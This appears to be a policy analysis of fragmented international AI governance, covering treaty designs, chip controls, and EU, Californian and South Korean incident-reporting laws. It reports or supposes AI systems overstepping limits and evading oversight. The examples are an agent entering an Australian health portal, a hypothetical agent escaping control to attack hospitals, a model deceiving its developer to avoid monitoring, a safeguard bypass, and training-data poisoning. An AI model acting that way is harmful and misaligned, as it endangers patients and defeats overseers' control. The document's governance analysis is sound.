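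The treaty would work like Nordhaus's club, but with much heavier penalties. To protect the first members from retaliation while the group is still weak, it would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Its supporters hope that once the group is large enough, the United States or China will join to gain an advantage over the other, and the last holdout will have to follow.

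The population requirement would be harder to meet. By a rough calculation from national statistics, the 20 countries that signed the September call for control have about 15% of world GDP but only 6% of the population. With the rest of the EU, they would have about a quarter of GDP and 9% of the population. They would still need India or several other very populous countries, and India did not even sign the voluntary call.

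Retaliation remains a problem after the treaty takes effect. The members would be supposed to share its costs, but Washington could offer each of them a separate deal to leave. Heavy penalties for leaving would discourage this, but they would also discourage countries from joining. Threatening force against two nuclear powers has little credibility, and using it could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

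The proposal acknowledges that timing is critical. If a superpower believes that superintelligence is close and would give it a decisive advantage, it may accept complete economic isolation for a while. In Nordhaus's inequality, *C* would then include the loss of that advantage, and no realistic trade penalty could outweigh it. American officials already describe AI as a race with China that they must not lose, so it may already be too late for a purely economic strategy to work on the United States. The strategy would have a better chance if a serious incident changed how American leaders saw the danger.

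Access to chips could reward countries for joining. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that countries should be able to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation. He thinks this could work because the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials. Many stages have one to three companies, while each sensitive good covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But Belfield wrote when the United States supported frontier regulation, and his plan builds on American export controls. If the United States stayed out, members would have to refuse chips to the country whose companies design most of them.

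### Which aims need American participation?

The answer depends on who has to act for a measure to succeed.

| Aim | Does it need the United States? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing released and open-weight models and sharing the results | No | Members can obtain the models and protect their own systems with what they learn |
| Common safety rules for government purchases | No | Members control their own spending |
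| Sharing reports of incidents | Partly | Members can report what happens on their territory but may not hear about incidents inside American companies |
| Limiting members' own military AI | No, but members may leave if they fear a country outside the agreement | Each government controls its own forces |
| Tracking new AI chips | Partly | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control key stages of production, but American companies design and buy most of the chips |
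| Monitoring existing AI chips | Yes | Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States |
| Stopping the largest training runs | Yes, and China too | Either country could continue alone |

The aims that need no American participation resemble the Mine Ban Treaty and the Pacific trade pact, because members get much of the benefit from their own actions. A limit on frontier development is closer to the Kyoto Protocol, but harder to make work, because one country outside the agreement could undo everyone else's work.

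Other countries could still prepare for such a limit. Barnett recommends recording where AI chips go, developing tamper-resistant ways to monitor their use, and keeping chip production concentrated. The countries that make the chips and chipmaking machines could start a register of new chips and fund monitoring research. Neither would stop an American company from training a model. But if the United States and China later wanted a limit, they would need a way to check each other's compliance, and developing one could take years if work started only then.

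## What does fragmented governance cost, and does it have benefits?

The best-documented harm from dividing AI governance among many bodies is that warnings about dangerous incidents do not reach every country they concern. There is much less evidence for other feared harms, such as developers moving to escape safety rules. Having several bodies also has benefits, particularly while the United States opposes global rules. Governments could repair much of the damage without creating a central institution.

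### Four kinds of fragmentation

The word "fragmentation" covers duplicated duties, differing standards, direct conflicts and gaps, and each does a different kind of damage.

Overlapping rules make companies do similar work twice. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must also write a safety and security framework, and this second document costs them money but doesn't reduce safety.

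Governments that regulate the same technology can set standards that cover different systems. The EU's computing threshold for its strictest duties is a tenth of South Korea's. Schwab and colleagues point out that the scope of Singapore's framework for generative AI depends on what a model produces. It covers a small image generator but not a general-purpose model that generates no content.

Direct conflicts, in which obeying one rule means breaking another, seem to be rare so far. The clearest current example involves governments. Washington has reportedly warned signatories of its June statement on AI opportunity that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and China's WAICO, according to Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026). Kazakhstan has already joined both. Companies could face a conflict if the US government barred foreigners from using a model, as it did in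 June 2026, and the EU's AI Office demanded access to that model.

Gaps between jurisdictions' rules can leave an incident covered by none of them. When an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal in June, Australia had no binding rule requiring developers to report it. California's law probably did not apply either, because nobody was hurt. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia therefore probably broke no AI reporting rule.

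### One incident under three laws

A hypothetical case illustrates these differences. An American company with annual revenue of $2 billion has signed the EU's Code of Practice and sells an AI agent built on its own model, which took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The agent evades the company's control and attacks hospital networks in Munich, San Diego and Busan, and delays in treatment seriously injure a patient in each city. The table covers only AI laws, although the hospitals may also have duties under data protection or cybersecurity law.

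| | EU | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require a report? | Yes, because the incident seriously harmed someone's health | Yes, because a loss of control caused bodily injury | No |
| Who must report? | The developer | The developer | No one |
| To whom? | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No one |
| How fast? | "Without undue delay"; within five days under the Code for a serious cyberattack | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No deadline |
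| Maximum penalty for not reporting | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None |

California's 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police, according to the law's text on CounselStack. The South Korean government would depend on the hospital, the company or a foreign government for a warning, unless its draft notice for operators of the most powerful models creates a reporting channel.

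Small changes to the case alter the results in the EU and California.

| What happens instead | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attacks the hospitals, but nobody is hurt | Report within five days under the Code if the breach is serious | Probably no report |
| Thieves steal the model's weights and have not yet used them | Report within five days under the Code | No report unless the theft leads to death or injury |
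| The model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, without causing harm | Depends largely on the developer's own judgement | Report if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
| Attackers use several companies' models for many small attacks | No report if each attack is minor | No report if each attack is minor |

Neither law is stricter in every case. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the kinds of harm that lawmakers had in mind. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, even if an AI system causes them only indirectly.

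California's definition of a reportable incident centers on catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Reportable incidents include harm from such a risk, as well as any theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury. Unlike the EU, California has a separate category for catastrophes but none for violations of fundamental rights.

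Gomez and colleagues also find weaknesses that the two laws share. Neither law counts related incidents together when each is too small to report alone, has a general requirement to report near misses, or requires faster reporting of irreversible harms. The EU's wording on fundamental rights is hard to apply under time pressure because a company may need legal analysis to determine whether a violation occurred.

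The researchers tested their own criteria on ten real or alleged incidents. Five met the criteria for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. In one of the five, more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence published false stories so that AI companies would collect them as training data. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors discovered the campaign. The developers' own systems gave no sign of it, so better reports from developers would not have been enough.

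### How strong is the evidence for the feared harms?

The Australian case is direct evidence that warnings can arrive late, and California's law would not reliably prevent a repeat. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the copies that lawmakers receive may omit what companies consider trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information. It could help researchers spot trends, but it would come too late to help a hospital during an attack.

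The need for secrecy does not justify this gap, because giving an affected government a confidential warning is much less risky than publishing one. Gomez and colleagues identify a deeper problem, which they call detection asymmetry. Developers usually see the first signs of danger but have the least incentive to report them, while the authorities that could judge the harm don't see them.

There is also good evidence that governments choose the forum that suits them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) applies the concept of "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states set up new institutions to contest existing rules. Pax Silica, which American officials present as an alternative to the UN's digital compact, also fits this description. Companies make similar choices. Google and Meta signed Trump's safety accord but not the more detailed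 Paris Call.

The damage from this behaviour is harder to show. Kenya and South Africa joined WAICO and still signed the Norwegian-Finnish call for mandatory testing, so joining a less demanding group did not stop them from supporting stricter rules. The bigger danger is that governments will use a weak agreement as an excuse to avoid a strong one. The New Delhi declaration makes that easy, but nobody can say how many of its signatories would otherwise have accepted binding rules.

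Governments may also lower their standards to attract investment. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that this is already happening. It attributes the EU's shift towards competitiveness to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and a wish for growth. It also notes that Britain promised AI regulation but then focused on winning American investment. This is a plausible reading of both cases, but the paper does not measure how much investment the governments stood to gain or lose, or whether weaker rules attracted any. The EU delayed its duties for high-risk uses but let its frontier rules take effect on schedule.

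California is an important counterexample because it keeps adding rules even though it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and has a great deal to lose if AI companies leave. In September 2026 it passed two laws on AI auditors. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November the state also proposed safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. California may be more confident about regulating these companies because moving would be costly for them.

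The fear that frontier developers will relocate to escape safety rules is still theoretical. Moving would not free them from the EU's AI Act, which applies to every company that sells a model in the EU. GovAI's study measured late releases, not relocation. Open-weight models are a greater concern in principle, because a developer could publish one from a country with few rules and people elsewhere could download it.

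The claim that multiple rulebooks favour large companies, which can absorb legal costs more easily, also rests mainly on theory. The strictest duties apply mainly to such companies. California reserves some of them for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the EU's safety duties start at a level of computing power that few start-ups can afford. Costs could still grow. Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that companies facing vague rules build a separate compliance system for each market, and that these systems later become expensive to merge.

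Fragmentation also makes it harder for small countries and civil society groups to influence AI policy. They may need to follow the UN dialogue, the Geneva summit, the G20 and the technical standards bodies. Unlike a large foreign ministry, a small one can't send experts to all of them.

### What several bodies can do better

When several bodies govern AI, governments can try different rules and copy those that work. For example, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that New York lawmakers dropped an earlier definition of a safety incident, which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and adopted California's. Companies now have one definition to learn instead of two.

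But governments can copy a rule without knowing whether it works. To learn which of their different rules work, countries need comparable results, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The increase could reflect more harm, more AI use or more thorough reporting.

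Fragmentation also makes governance less vulnerable to a single failure. If a central AI institution lost its funding or came under the influence of the companies it supervised, there might be no other body able to replace it. But several bodies provide a backup only if they don't all depend on the same thing. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, no organisation outside the United States had access, so a dozen testing institutes were no better than one. The bodies are more independent in reporting and enforcement, where the EU can fine a developer even if California does nothing.

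The strongest argument for having several bodies is that they allow progress when one state blocks a forum, as happened with landmines. In AI, the Norwegian-Finnish call and the Paris Call would probably not exist in their present form if their organisers had needed American approval. Both set out common demands, but neither is binding.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* goes further and recommends embracing fragmentation, on the grounds that AI governance will increasingly emerge where people use the technology, such as in banks and laboratories. This advice makes sense for uses like credit decisions, which differ from country to country. It is much less convincing for dangerous abilities a model acquires in training, because a bank's supervisor cannot change how a developer trains a model.

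### Would a central institution work better?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp drew six considerations from the history of other international institutions in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). Their list predates all of the current frontier laws but is still useful. The last column applies it to today's AI bodies.

| Consideration | Does it favour a central body? | Example from history | AI governance today |
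|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | Yes | World trade rules are so strong that environmental negotiators avoid conflicting with them | No international body has comparable power over AI |
| Efficiency and participation | Yes | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements strain governments' resources | Small delegations cannot follow every forum |
| Slowness and brittleness | No | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months among 125 from 1986 | A treaty could be out of date before it took effect |
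| Breadth against depth | No | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | The New Delhi declaration has 90 countries and no safety duties |
| Forum shopping | It depends | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to forums that suited them | China and the United States have founded rival groups |
| Policy coordination | It depends | Separate trade agreements gradually merged into the World Trade Organization | Testing institutes share methods, but reporting laws are not connected |

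These considerations conflict most over American membership. A central body without the United States would lack authority over most frontier developers, but one designed to win American support today would probably have no real powers and could prevent a better one from forming. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation, because existing institutions are hard to reform.

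Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same issue, with no hierarchy among them, a regime complex. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004. Robert Keohane and Victor applied it to climate policy in 2011, placing it between a single comprehensive regime and a scattering of unconnected institutions. They thought a loosely linked set could adapt better than any comprehensive regime that governments would realistically accept, but doubted that it would cut emissions fast enough.

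AI governance fits this description. Its institutions share members, and none can overrule the others. The 2026 paper on WAICO summarises an analysis of more than a hundred AI institutions, which found them concentrated in Europe and only weakly specialised. Weak specialisation helps explain why many bodies publish principles but none collects incident reports from all developers. Keohane and Victor's argument also suggests that critics should compare today's arrangement with a central body that governments would actually join, not an ideal one.

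Cihon and colleagues suggest monitoring whether a regime complex's rules conflict, whether its institutions coordinate, and whether it fills gaps by itself. AI governance does fairly well on conflict, since its rules more often differ than contradict one another. Coordination is uneven. Testing institutes run joint exercises, and WAICO's members have promised to work with the UN, but Washington reportedly wants countries to choose between groups. AI governance does worst at filling gaps, especially in incident reporting.

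*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that a regime complex describes commercial AI well but not AI that governments treat as a strategic asset, where the United States controls exports and China is pushing for self-sufficiency. The distinction is useful but hard to apply to a frontier model. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, was a consumer product on 11 June 2026 and the subject of an American export order the next day.

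### Repairs without a world regulator

Shared definitions are a good place to start because reporting duties and common tests depend on them. Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or its subtypes in 17 jurisdictions, and most describe what a model produces rather than what it can do. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Matthijs Maas proposes focusing on capabilities. That would suit frontier safety, since a text generator that can plan a cyberattack needs different rules from one that can't.

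*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, European and Chinese policy documents, concludes that the three jurisdictions may be regulating different things even when they all speak of AI safety. The mismatch is serious between the EU, whose Code addresses loss of control, and China, whose main rules for generative AI concentrate on content. It is smaller between the EU and California, which both worry about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so those two could agree on definitions first.

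Mutual recognition agreements, in which one government accepts another's test results instead of requiring its own tests, would reduce duplicated work. California law already offers a similar model. The state's emergency office can let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The law does not cover foreign rules, but lawmakers could extend it to them.

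California's auditor laws could also provide a basis for recognising private tests. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to register and explain which international or national standards they use, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The governor has since brought some deadlines forward. The laws do not require developers to get an audit, so at first they will regulate auditors more than developers.

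Under mutual recognition, companies may choose the most lenient tester. Governments could limit this by agreeing on minimum methods, checking a sample of results and keeping the right to reject a report. They should also be slower to recognise tests for loss of control, because their methods are less settled than those of simpler security checks.

A common format for incident reports would address the best-documented harm. The OECD has proposed one with 29 items. A form that long suits an investigation better than an emergency, when an affected government mainly needs to know what happened, whether it is still happening and what to switch off.

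Other fields have solved this problem by reporting in stages. Under EU cybersecurity law, organisations in critical sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Under international health rules, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, or likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The government must do this even if it does not yet know the cause.

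Gomez and colleagues propose a similar procedure for AI. Three kinds of event would trigger an international response before any harm was confirmed: a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, someone steals the weights of a dangerous model, or an AI system escapes its developer's control. For other incidents, officials would consider how severe the harm was, whether it could cross borders and whether it was reversible. In the hospital example, South Korea would get a warning, whatever its own AI law required, because the agent had escaped control.

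A group of countries could adopt this procedure without the United States, but they would still need information from American developers. The EU can demand some of it by law. Other governments could make prompt warnings a condition of selling in their markets, and California could allow its officials to share reports with affected countries. Fear of punishment may discourage some companies from reporting, so India's national guidelines propose an incident database that carries no threat of penalties. That approach suits near misses better than serious incidents, since a company that hides a serious danger should face a fine.

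Technical standards would make the other repairs easier. If testers measure a model's hacking ability the same way, for example, a regulator in one country can understand a result from another. Experts can often agree on a measurement even when their governments disagree about how much risk to accept. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes this kind of cooperation in forums that work on shared problems without demanding uniform regulation. Standards cannot replace political decisions about risk, because even an accurately measured danger may have no legal consequence.

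### Must governments wait for a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles can bring about global coordination. The United States and China put national advantage first, companies hold most of the information, and international institutions cannot enforce their decisions. They think rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too harmful. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 led to international agreements on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks.

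Others expect practice to converge first through shared tests and standards, a view that Schwab and colleagues attribute to Cyrus Hodes, the founder of AI Safety Connect. New York's decision to use California's definition is a small example. But Schwab and colleagues found few binding duties, which shows that practice still has far to go.

The events of 2026 partly support both views. After AI agents broke into outside systems, 20 countries called for control of frontier AI, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warnings. The incidents moved governments to act, but not to accept binding international rules. Supporters of the crisis view could reply that the incidents were too mild.

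A worse incident might not bring countries together. In June, a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards led Washington to cut off foreign users, including allied governments. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that a global emergency can divide countries. Relying on a crisis to unite countries is especially dangerous with AI because some possible harms, such as the release of an engineered virus, would be irreversible.

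The two views lead to much the same advice. Wilkinson and colleagues find that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring systems. They recommend drafting agreements in advance, giving AI security institutes formal emergency powers and setting up direct contacts between governments. These steps would also help practice converge without a crisis. Governments could begin by rehearsing the hospital attack together to find out how long a report in Brussels or Sacramento would take to reach Seoul.
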